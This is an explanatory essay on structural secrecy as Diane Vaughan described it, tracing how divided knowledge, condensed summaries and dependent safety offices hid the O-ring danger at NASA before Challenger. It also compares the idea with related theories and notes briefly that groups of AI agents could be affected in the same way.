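# Structural secrecy: how divided knowledge hides faults in organizations and in groups of AI systems

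## What structural secrecy means and where the idea comes from

Structural secrecy is a term from the sociology of organizations. It describes how an organization's structure, and the fact that some members depend on others for information, can hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She has since suggested that structural secrecy also played a part in the Enron scandal and in the US military's abuse of prisoners in Iraq. It could also occur in groups of AI agents (language models that act over many steps, usually with tools) when each agent has only some of the facts.

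### Two harmless facts

An invented example shows the basic mechanism. A pump manufacturer's purchasing department has switched to a cheaper seal that withstands 80 °C. The purchasing staff see nothing wrong because the company's data sheet gives 60 °C as the normal running temperature. The service staff know that one customer, a dairy, flushes its pumps every night with water at 95 °C, but this doesn't worry them because the seals they are used to withstand 120 °C. Nobody in the company knows that the new seals will fail at the dairy.

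Logicians and computer scientists would say the company has distributed knowledge of the fault. Distributed knowledge is what a group could deduce if its members combined all their information, whether or not any one member knows it. Logicians and computer scientists make this exact by listing the possibilities that each member can't rule out. In the pump case, the seal's limit is either 80 or 120 °C and the hottest water that passes through it is either 60 or 95 °C, which gives four combinations. The only faulty one is the 80 °C seal with 95 °C water.

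- The purchasing staff know the limit is 80 °C, which leaves them with (80, 60) and (80, 95).
- The service staff know the water reaches 95 °C, which leaves them with (80, 95) and (120, 95).

The fault is the only combination that appears on both lists. In general, a group has distributed knowledge of a statement when the statement is true in every possibility that appears on all the members' lists.

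The definition ignores the effort it takes to pool knowledge and draw conclusions from it. To find the fault, somebody in the company would have to ask a question that neither department has any reason to ask, because each has filled the gap in its knowledge with an assumption that used to be true. The fault can also stay hidden without anyone lying. The purchasing staff can truthfully tell the director that the new seal meets the specification, and the service staff can truthfully say that the dairy is satisfied.

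### Vaughan's definition and its three sources

*Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), an interview with Vaughan, recounts that in December 1985 she was invited to write a paper for a panel on secrecy in organizations. She planned to write about how the structure of organizations keeps people from knowing and understanding. Challenger broke up the following month, and at first she thought it was a case of misconduct, in which managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how that hypothesis failed in the thirteenth month of her project. She checked the three most controversial rule violations alleged by the presidential commission against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules.

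Damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, the O-rings, had recurred for years. Vaughan had to explain why nobody outside the group that worked on the boosters had stepped in, if managers had not hidden the damage. She gives her answer in a chapter of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) titled "Structural Secrecy".

Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, an article that summarizes the book, defines structural secrecy broadly as the way the structure of organizations, and of their relations with regulators, gets in the way of knowing and understanding what goes on in the workplace. In *System Effects*, a chapter from 2005, she writes more narrowly that "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight". The pump company fits the first definition easily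 but the second less well, because the director doesn't know there is a problem, so the question of how serious it is never comes up.

In these accounts, three things hide information. The most familiar is the division of labour. As an organization grows, people in one part of it can no longer see what people in another part do, and hierarchy and geographic distance separate them further. Specialization separates even people who work on the same corridor. People who do one task may not understand the terms used in another, or may take them to mean something different. At NASA, for example, "catastrophe" was an official category for ranking the effects of failures, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same ranking as the boosters. So an engineer's memo that warned of catastrophe alarmed the commission after the accident far more than it had alarmed his colleagues before it. Vaughan also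 describes a version with legal consequences, in which each employee's act is legitimate but the acts together amount to a violation, and some of the people involved don't know it.

Information also loses detail as it moves up an organization, because executive summaries leave things out to convey the main points. Requiring wide distribution does little to fix this, since it gives each person more to read and much of it goes unread. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels, from contractor up to headquarters, for certifying that a shuttle was fit to launch. According to Vaughan, people at the lowest level spent whole days arguing over thick packages of engineering charts, but by the top level the review was down to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had been dropped.

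The remaining source is that overseers depend on the people they oversee for information, money and authority. Vaughan describes the Flight Readiness Review as openly adversarial, with outsiders aggressively attacking the engineers' analyses. But those outsiders had no hands-on contact with the boosters and could challenge only what the engineers showed them. NASA's internal safety organization got its money and authority from the agency it was supposed to check, and it could not run its own tests.

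These sources reinforce one another. A company that responds to the division of labour by circulating more reports gives its managers more than they can read. The managers then need summaries, and whoever writes the summaries decides what the overseers can question.

### How it differs from concealment

The word "secrecy" is a little misleading here. Costas and Grey's *Secrecy at Work* begins with the philosopher Sissela Bok's definition of secrecy as the methods and practices of concealment. On this view concealment has to be intentional, because people who keep a secret are to some degree aware of whom they share information with and whom they keep it from. Structural secrecy doesn't require intent, so it falls outside this definition. Vaughan makes the same distinction by calling the deliberate kind "individual secrecy". She rejects it as an explanation for what happened at NASA, arguing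 that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring damage.

Structural secrecy and deliberate concealment can look identical to the director. Suppose a purchasing manager at the pump company had heard about the dairy's hot water and left it out of his report to save the cheaper contract. The director would have the same gap in her knowledge, and the seal would fail on the same night. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs evidence of what the manager knew and when. Some cases fall in between, such as an executive who arranges the reporting lines so that bad news will not reach him. The structure keeps him ignorant, but he intended that, so the case belongs with concealment.

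The distinction affects what punishment can achieve. The threat of punishment may deter someone who knows he is hiding a danger, but it won't deter people who believe that they have followed every rule and that the product is safe. Vaughan writes that people must be held responsible for harm, but she objects that punishment leaves in place the conditions that produced the harm.

### The rest of Vaughan's explanation

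Vaughan uses structural secrecy to explain why outsiders did not intervene, and two other concepts to explain why the engineers and managers closest to the boosters were content to go on flying. The normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to accept a departure from expected performance because nothing has yet gone wrong. The culture of production is the set of beliefs about cost, schedule and rule-following that made continuing seem normal. Vaughan argues that the three together produced both the Challenger accident and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which followed years of damage from falling foam.

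Vaughan does not always divide these concepts in the same way. Flights with O-ring damage alternated with flights that had little or none, so the engineers kept getting mixed signals about whether they had solved the problem. Vaughan discusses this pattern under structural secrecy in the 2004 article, but in the 1998 article and the 2005 chapter she treats it as part of how the engineers came to accept the damage. The second approach seems better, because a lucky run of flights could mislead even an engineer who worked alone, with no organization to divide or filter what she knew.

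### Older ideas: incubation and uncertainty absorption

Vaughan writes that accidents have a long "incubation period", a term from the British sociologist Barry Turner. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Turner studied the public inquiries into three major disasters to find the conditions under which large-scale failures of intelligence develop. Their common features included rigid institutional beliefs, "decoy" phenomena that drew attention away from the real hazard, and neglect of outsiders' complaints. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) drew on eleven years of British inquiries and set out a sequence of stages through which disasters develop.

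The sequence begins with beliefs about hazards, and matching precautions, that people generally regard as adequate. During the incubation period, events that conflict with those beliefs build up, but people overlook or misread them. People in the organization come to see some of the warning signs as normal, and safeguards decay or never get built. Then a precipitating event exposes the conflict. Harm follows, then rescue, and finally people revise their beliefs, often through an inquiry.

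Turner's definition of a disaster reflects this. A disaster involves the collapse of precautions that a culture had until then accepted as adequate, according to the Portuguese teaching slides *A incubação dos desastres*, which draw on the 1997 edition he wrote with Nick Pidgeon. The slides add that knowledge about risk is unevenly distributed in society, and raise the question of who is actually surprised when a disaster happens. In the pump company's case, a cleaner at the dairy who mopped up a slightly larger puddle each morning might be less surprised than the director.

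James March and Herbert Simon had already described one of the steps by which such knowledge is lost. In *Organizations* (1958), they used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when a person draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence or doubts behind it. The recipient cannot check the reasoning and has to rely on her confidence in the sender. Large organizations could hardly work otherwise, because a director who read every test record would have no time for anything else. This makes the loss difficult to eliminate.

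Vaughan's idea differs somewhat from both. Turner's incubation period is largely about signs that people overlooked or misunderstood, whereas NASA's engineers noticed the O-ring damage, recorded it, analysed it and presented it for review. Uncertainty absorption describes a single act of communication, while Vaughan showed that the bodies set up to catch errors could depend on the same communications as everyone else, so another level of review might add an approval without catching the error.

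### Normal accidents

Structural secrecy is also easy to confuse with the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. The theory concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. In such a system, two or more small failures can combine unexpectedly and set off a cascade, even if everyone tries hard to be safe. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought the system's design made them inevitable over time. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where he argued that the operators could not have immediately understood what the combined faults were doing.

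In Perrow's theory, accidents are caused by failures interacting, and that cause would remain even if everyone in the plant shared all they knew. Nobody knew that those particular faults would coincide that day, so nobody could have reported it. In the pump company, by contrast, a single conversation would have been enough. A normal accident may also unfold in minutes, whereas the problems at NASA went on for years, which, as Vaughan points out, gave people more opportunity to intervene.

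The two theories partly overlap. Complex technology needs many specialists, which divides knowledge further, and Perrow and Vaughan both found that added safety measures can make matters worse. Perrow saw an extra safety device as another part that can interact with the rest of the system, while Vaughan saw extra reporting rules as adding to paperwork that people already lacked time to read.

### Losing a fact and losing its seriousness

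An organization can lose two things between the people who do the work and the people who oversee it. One is a fact, as at the pump company, where the director did not know that the seal was too weak for the dairy. She would have known if anyone had put the two departments' information side by side.

It can also lose the seriousness of a fact that everybody knows. Suppose the new seals do not burst but leak slightly after each flush. A technician writes that the leak has grown every week, that he does not know why, and that he has tested only two pumps. His manager condenses this to "minor leakage, within tolerance". The director now knows about the leak, but she does not know that it is growing, that the technician cannot explain it, or that he has tested only two pumps. She needed all of this to judge how bad the leak was. Vaughan means this kind of loss when she says that the seriousness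 of the O-ring problem stayed secret while the damage itself was common knowledge.

The two losses require different evidence and different remedies. If minutes show that a manager heard about a problem, the fact was not lost, but he may not have heard how bad it was. Pooling information can recover a missing fact, but it does little to show how serious a problem is if people share only conclusions that already leave out the doubts.

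Vaughan's own case also complicates the claim that the structure kept the seriousness of a problem from the overseers, because that claim suggests somebody lower down had grasped it. Vaughan holds that the engineers themselves had judged the boosters an acceptable risk in the years before the final launch. Two investigators charted O-ring damage against temperature for every flight only after the accident, and they found a clear link with cold. No one had drawn that chart earlier, so it could not have been withheld from the overseers. On this reading, the seriousness of the problem was closer to distributed knowledge, something that people could have worked out from the records NASA and its contractor already had.

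## How information about the O-rings moved through NASA before Challenger

Whether anyone could have worked out the danger from those records depends on which of them each group had, and when. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, collected the memos, review charts and tracking records and questioned many of the people involved. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, designed and built the booster motors. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the boosters and supervised Thiokol. The Johnson Space Center in Houston ran the overall shuttle program, and headquarters in Washington made the final decision on each launch.

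### What the O-rings did and why cold mattered

The motor in each booster consisted of four segments, which workers stacked on end at the launch site. The lower edge of each segment slotted into a channel around the top of the one below. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, ran around each joint to keep the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat.

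The designers expected the gas at ignition to push on the putty and compress the air behind it. The air would then force the first ring, called the primary, into the gap between the metal surfaces. If the primary leaked, the secondary ring would seal the joint. The rings had only a fraction of a second to seal, because the rising pressure also bent the joint and widened the gap. They sat squashed in their grooves before launch, so they had to spring back quickly enough to stay in contact with the metal as it moved away.

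Cold rubber springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed the joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the ring kept touching the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The commission put the coldest parts of Challenger's joints at about 28°F (−2°C) at launch.

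If a ring was slow to seal, hot gas leaked past it, which the engineers called blow-by. Gas could also damage a ring that had sealed properly, by shooting through a hole in the putty and eroding one spot. Blow-by was more dangerous because a ring loses rubber much faster while gas is flowing around it. Thiokol told Marshall in August 1985 that the secondary ring, the backup, would seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, but that its chances of sealing then fell and were slight after 0.33 seconds.

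### The first erosion and the missing backup

Doubts about the joint began before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, Thiokol's engineers filled a motor case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened where they had calculated it would close. They did not think this would cause serious problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed and drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

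An O-ring was first damaged in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm), the deepest erosion found in a joint between segments on any recovered booster. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the headquarters review that cleared the next flight. Yet NASA's administrator, James Beggs, had apparently been told within a month. The commission's notes cite a memo to him about the damage from General Abrahamson, a headquarters official, dated 8 December 1981.

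A year later, NASA stopped officially counting the joint's secondary O-ring as a backup. NASA rated a part "Criticality 1R" if its complete failure could kill the crew but it had a backup, and "Criticality 1" if it had none. The joint had been rated 1R since November 1980, although according to the entry recording that rating, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall accepted that it could not rely on the secondary ring and changed the rating to Criticality 1 on 17 December 1982. The joint now violated a shuttle rule requiring such systems to survive a single failure. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at headquarters, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight.

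The people who handled the waiver did not believe it. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the shuttle program at Johnson, told the commission he had assumed that both seals would work except when manufacturing tolerances added up badly. Senior managers at Marshall thought so too, but neither the waiver nor the list of critical items mentioned this exception. People at Marshall and Thiokol kept labeling the joint 1R in documents long after the change. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, testified that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup.

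The O-ring waiver was more alarming than the opinions of the people who signed it. Anyone at headquarters who read it would have learned that one failed ring could destroy the shuttle. The managers responsible would probably have told a reader who asked that the second ring would almost always work.

### The four levels of review

The Flight Readiness Review let people outside the booster project object to such judgments. The table shows who took part at the time of Challenger's last flight and what information they had.

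| Level | Who took part | What they received | What they could check | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Thiokol's engineers and managers | Rings from recovered boosters, test results | They could inspect the rings and run tests | Charts and a signed certificate |
| III | Marshall's project managers, then its director | Thiokol's charts and certificate | Marshall's engineers could run tests and dispute Thiokol's figures | A shorter briefing and Marshall's joint position |
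| II | Arnold Aldrich, shuttle program manager at Johnson | Endorsements from each project, reports of anomalies | Mainly what the projects had chosen to report | The program's certification |
| I | Jesse Moore, head of space flight at headquarters, with the chief engineer, center directors and senior contractors | A briefing from each project | Little beyond the charts and the answers to their questions | An order that the shuttle was ready, subject to open work |

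Marshall held several reviews within Level III. A commission appendix lists review boards for the motor, the booster, the Shuttle Projects Office and the center as a whole, all of which met before the Level I briefing, so a chart could pass through four meetings at Marshall before headquarters saw it. After the Level I briefing, a Mission Management Team took over for the last 48 hours and met the day before launch to hear about any new problems.

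The reviews did bring out objections. In February 1984 a flight came back with O-ring erosion in a joint between segments and in the joint where the nozzle meets the motor. Thiokol argued at Marshall on 8 March that this was acceptable. It calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with a simulated 0.095 inches of erosion had held pressure. George Morefield, the chief engineer of another contractor, knew the similar joints on the Titan rocket. He wrote the next day to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, that the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's, and recommended a panel to study the putty.

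Level I heard Thiokol's argument on 30 March and approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur. But Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, ordered a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984, and the final response came in August 1985. The shuttle flew eight times between the plan and the final response, according to the commission's list of launches.

### How a finding became a premise

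On the flight of 24 January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight. Gas blew past primary rings in two joints between segments, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Mulloy, a manager at Marshall, tried to get more information into the process by sending an urgent message asking for a full history of the problem at the next review.

On 8 February, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis yet. It identified temperature as a factor for the first time and concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". A few days later, Mulloy took an 18-page version to the Shuttle Projects Office. It still included the warning that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but its conclusion, as quoted by the commission, was only "Condition is acceptable." On 21 February, Level I saw one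 page, which described the problem as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy", referred the reader to the March 1984 review, and did not mention temperature.

The one-page chart shortened the earlier argument and also applied it to a different kind of damage. The March 1984 review had considered jets of gas striking a ring that had already sealed. Mulloy later explained that the 0.090-inch limit applied only if the primary ring sealed, whereas in January 1985 gas had passed the rings before they sealed. "Redundancy" meant the secondary ring, which NASA had officially stopped relying on in December 1982. To challenge the chart, a Level I reviewer would have had to remember what the earlier argument assumed, know that the new damage broke that assumption, and recall the waiver in his own office's files.

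An adversarial procedure could end up ratifying the original finding because the evidence each board could question already included the approval of earlier boards. Approval at Level I then gave the finding more authority when it returned to Marshall as a reference for the next flight. Vaughan describes how the evidence and conclusions of the project's engineers passed up the hierarchy and became the basis for further assessments. In the 1985 chart, a conclusion from the top also supported a new assessment lower down.

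The rules for reporting problems reinforced this. Mulloy testified that he asked whether new damage lay within the project's "experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. Each flight that returned with damaged rings widened that base, so similar damage on later flights seemed less new. Aldrich later searched the anomaly reports that the booster project had sent to Level II and found that the project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly. His office was supposed to track anomalies from flight to flight, but the erosion never entered the system.

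NASA's index to the commission's appendices gives only a rough idea of how attention to the O-rings rose and fell, because it covers only the charts that the commission chose to reprint. It lists 49 O-ring charts from the reviews after the cold flight and another 49 from the reviews for the July 1985 flight. It lists one chart each for the flights of October 1985 and January 1986, although damage had continued during those months.

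### The launch constraint and the headquarters briefing

On 25 June 1985, Thiokol's staff took apart a nozzle joint from a flight that had launched in April. The primary ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, when the predicted maximum was 0.070 inches. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it had held. A headquarters engineer was present, and Weeks received a memo about the burn-through three days later. Headquarters also heard an analysis of the failure at the Level I review on 2 July, but the presenters did not point out how far the damage exceeded the prediction.

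The proposed fix was to test the joint for leaks at a higher air pressure, to make sure the putty was not hiding a faulty seal. Thiokol and Marshall knew that this pressure could blow more holes in the putty, and that these holes let jets of gas through. The share of flights with damaged nozzle O-rings had already risen from 12 to 56 percent after an earlier increase in pressure, and it reached 88 percent after the latest one.

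Marshall also placed a launch constraint on the nozzle problem in July. Under Marshall's rules, launches should then have waited until someone resolved the problem or gave a sufficient reason to expect that it would not recur. Mulloy could both impose and waive the constraint, and he waived it for six flights in a row. He told the commission that the constraint obliged him to present the problem again at each review, but the commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any review briefing. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, did not know about them. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known either, although company letters cited the number of the record that contained the constraint.

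Headquarters received a thorough account of the O-rings on 19 August 1985, when managers from Thiokol and Marshall gave a briefing in Washington that listed every earlier case of erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the joints between segments the most critical problem and recommended faster work on a solution. They also said it was safe to keep flying if crews followed certain precautions with the joints. The managers asked for more tests at hot and cold temperatures, but their conclusions did not name cold as a cause of damage.

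The commission judged that this history was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Headquarters therefore had the main facts about erosion and a recommendation to keep flying. But the briefing had bypassed Level II. Aldrich testified that neither headquarters nor Marshall had brought these discussions through his office. A request for new motor casings to test a redesigned joint had also bypassed him, because money for that work went directly between Marshall and headquarters. He said that if the budget had gone through his office, he would have seen that something was going on.

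Some of the strongest warnings stayed inside Thiokol. On 31 July, Boisjoly wrote in a memo that a failure like the one in the nozzle could happen in a joint between segments and kill the crew. According to a copy at the Online Ethics Center, he addressed it to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, and copied four colleagues at the company. Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When asked whether he had told anyone, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

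The constraint then disappeared from the tracking system. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems, and Thiokol proposed closing this one while a task force was still working on it. When asked why, Brian Russell of Thiokol said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, Marshall's motor manager, said they had rejected the proposal but that staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy blamed this error for the constraint's absence from Challenger's reviews. The dates only partly support his explanation. An entry noting Thiokol's request appeared on 18 December, but the entry that called the problem closed came on 23 January, eight days after the Level I review. The constraint had also been missing from the earlier briefings.

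At that review, on 15 January 1986, no one raised any issues with the boosters. The commission found no mention of O-ring problems in several inches of paperwork.

### The night before launch

On 27 January high winds forced NASA to postpone the launch until the next morning. At about one o'clock that afternoon, Wear asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the cold forecast. The question reached Ebeling in Utah, and he called a meeting of engineers at about 2:30, Florida time. The engineers were worried because the forecast was far below the temperatures at which the shuttle had flown. Meanwhile the Mission Management Team, which included Moore, Aldrich and Mulloy, discussed the effect of the cold on the launch pad and asked everyone to call if problems arose.

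Two Marshall managers came away from the first telephone conference, at 5:45, with different impressions. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. He suggested that Marshall's director, William Lucas, join the next call and that someone alert Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, thought Thiokol was raising questions that needed study. He decided not to take the matter to Level II.

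The main conference began at about 8:45 and connected 14 people at Thiokol in Utah, 15 at Marshall and 5 at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida by audio only. Thiokol's engineers had spent the afternoon preparing their own charts, some typed and some handwritten, and were still faxing them as the meeting approached. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, recalled that the discussion started before all the charts had arrived.

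Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the primary ring and might delay its sealing until the secondary ring could no longer take over. Lund then presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Someone objected that a flight in October 1985 had suffered blow-by at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the blow-by on the 53°F flight had been much worse. He had inspected the hardware and seen coal-black grease between the rings, spread over a far wider arc. The others asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't.

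Everyone on the call now knew that both flights had suffered blow-by. But to people who had not handled the rings, the two cases looked like evidence against a link with temperature. Boisjoly treated them differently because of what he had seen, and the hurried charts conveyed little of that.

The group also overlooked a comparison that could have supported him. The managers looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. They did not include the flights without damage. When the commission did so for the joints between segments, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. (The twenty include one flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

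Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation. Mulloy argued that the evidence did not undermine the existing case for relying on the primary ring. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but added that he would not recommend a launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted about half an hour.

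During the break, the people at each of the three sites talked among themselves. In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, using photographs and a sketch, until they felt nobody was listening. Thiokol's senior vice president, Jerry Mason, said the managers had to decide and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At Kennedy, McDonald told Mulloy and Reinartz that he did not see how NASA could launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lower limit for the motor. At Marshall, Hardy consulted his main advisers, and none disagreed with his reading of the data.

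When the line reopened at about 11:00, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The people at Marshall and Kennedy had not heard the Utah engineers' final objections, and the people in Utah and at Marshall had not heard McDonald's. Hardy had taken a remark McDonald made just before the break as support for launching. He would have taken the silence to mean that the contractor had studied the question again and changed its mind.

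Divided information explains only part of the decision that night, because Thiokol's four senior managers had heard all their engineers' objections and recommended the launch anyway. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Lund said that Thiokol was used to proving that a motor was ready to fly, but this time felt it had to prove that the motor would fail. Pressure and a reversed burden of proof can both affect a decision even when the people making it have all the facts.

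### What the launch officials never heard

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters, but they did not mention the argument over the O-rings. Mulloy defended the omission in his testimony. He said that Level III was responsible for the concern and had resolved it, and that the launch would break no temperature rule for the joint because none existed.

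Lucas heard about it at 5:00 the next morning. By his account, Reinartz told him that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the weather but that everyone had agreed there was no problem. Lucas also learned that some of them had at first recommended against launching below 53°F, and he saw Kilminster's signed statement supporting the launch. He did not tell Moore or Aldrich, because Reinartz, not he, reported to Aldrich. He said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

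Moore, Aldrich, Thomas, and Richard Smith, the director of Kennedy, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. He said this after seven people had died, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done. But because the officials did not know of the objections, they had no chance to question the engineers about them.

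A separate warning became much less clear that morning, even though NASA officials heard it directly from Rockwell, which built the orbiter. The company was worried that ice on the launch pad could damage the orbiter. Rocco Petrone, a Rockwell executive in California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company considered the launch unsafe. One of them recalled saying at the 9:00 meeting that Rockwell could not "assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich, who ran the meeting, remembered hearing about a small additional risk that Rockwell could not quantify. The commission ruled out ice as a cause of the accident and found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous.

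### Which facts were lost, and how much seriousness

Managers at Levels I and II did not hear about the launch constraint or its waivers, Thiokol's concern that cold had worsened the damage in January 1985, or Thiokol's first recommendation on the night before the launch. Somebody at Marshall knew each of these facts and could have passed it on in a sentence.

Headquarters did hear about the erosion itself, in reviews and at the August briefing. The commission's reprinted charts show that in September 1984 a summary of damage from one flight went through two boards at Marshall and on to Level I. But the reasons to worry mostly disappeared. The one-page chart of February 1985 reported the damage but left out the cold, the doubts about the backup and the difference between jet erosion and blow-by.

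Nobody had yet worked out the link between temperature and damage, so it belongs in neither group. Even if Marshall had sent every existing chart to headquarters, someone there would still have had to combine the records to find the link.

Vaughan's statement that "everyone at the agency knew" about the O-ring problem and its history is therefore too broad. It is fairly accurate about the erosion, at least for people who attended the reviews, although John Young, the chief astronaut, wrote after the accident of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Vaughan's statement is not accurate about the constraint, the warnings about cold or the dispute on the night before the launch.

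The organization's structure does not account for all of these gaps either. The commission was troubled that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and settle them internally. Mulloy and Reinartz knew about Thiokol's objections when they telephoned Aldrich but chose not to mention them. They may have thought the matter was closed, in which case they were not trying to deceive him. Marshall's failure to report the launch constraint to Level II is harder to excuse in this way, because NASA's rules expressly required that report.

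## Safety offices that depend on the people they oversee

A rule that managers must report problems doesn't help an overseer much if the managers don't think they have one. She then has to find the problem herself, which takes evidence, money and authority. If she gets these from the people she oversees, she will mostly see what they already call a problem.

The pump company could have this problem if it appointed a safety inspector, even if nobody hid anything from her. If she examined only the pumps that the service staff had marked as faulty, she would never look at the dairy's. If the purchasing department paid for her time, its manager could decide that seals needed no inspection this year. And if she could only give advice, he could ignore it and keep the cheaper seal.

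### Overseers inside and outside NASA

NASA's safety offices depended on its programs for money long before the shuttle flew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), from the official inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Columbia, traces this dependence back to a headquarters office for reliability and quality in the early 1960s. The human spaceflight program funded that office, which had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963.

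In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. Congress then required NASA to set up separate safety offices at headquarters and at the human spaceflight centers, but the offices still got their money through the programs they oversaw. Congress also created an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, to review NASA's safety studies and operating plans.

By 1986 NASA's internal safety offices had lost staff even though the shuttle was flying more often, and NASA was leaving more of the safety work to contractors. The offices also could not run their own tests. According to Vaughan, safety staff heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had defined it as serious, and the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Nobody from the safety organization took part in the teleconference on the night before Challenger's launch, and the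 Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that no one thought to call them.

The outside panel was freer to criticize. In a 1985 report, it told NASA that the shuttle was not an operational vehicle and that the agency should stop treating it as one. NASA did not take the advice. But the panel inspected NASA only infrequently, and Vaughan argues that this limited what it could find. Visitors can tell from a launch schedule that an agency is attempting too much, but they are less likely to discover that a chart relies on a backup seal the agency has officially stopped counting on.

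### What NASA built after Challenger

The Rogers Commission called NASA's safety program "silent" and recommended a new headquarters office to run it. NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, created the office in July 1986, but it lacked much of what the commission had asked for.

| What the commission recommended | What NASA did |
|---|---|
| A safety office whose head reports directly to NASA's administrator | Created the office and abolished the post of chief engineer |
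| Direct authority over safety throughout the agency | Let each center keep its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director |
| Enough staff to oversee safety | Added staff at first, then cut them when budgets fell |
| Independence from the programs | Left the centers' safety offices dependent on program money |

The programs bought safety services from the centers, and their budgets affected how much they could buy. A safety office that displeased a program therefore risked losing income. Reporting lines also overlapped at the Johnson Space Center, where one official represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters on safety. He ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters while advising the shuttle program's manager, so he was expected to assess his own work independently.

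The board and Vaughan agree that this dependence weakened oversight, but their views are not independent, because Vaughan joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006). The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, provides better corroboration because it reached a similar conclusion in 1990, years before her book on Challenger appeared. It found that "NASA did not have an independent and effective safety organization", because the centers' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they had to oversee. The auditors favored central funding, but NASA never adopted it.

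In 1996 NASA began to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor would oversee production and safety, and NASA would monitor its work through reviews and metrics, which NASA called "insight". NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and lost many of the experienced engineers who could have judged the contractor's work. From 2001 the program also let Boeing, which analyzed hazards for United Space Alliance, consider one subsystem at a time instead of the shuttle as a whole.

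The outside panel reviewed the new contract in November 1996 and concluded that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. That may have been true at the time, since the effects took years to appear. Three years later, after several close calls, a team NASA had appointed to study the shuttle found that the safety organization was not independent enough and that the program was using past success to justify greater risks.

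In 2002, a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, so that it could stop any launch. But the key would not have given the body evidence of its own, and with only the program's analyses to go on, the body would rarely have had grounds to refuse.

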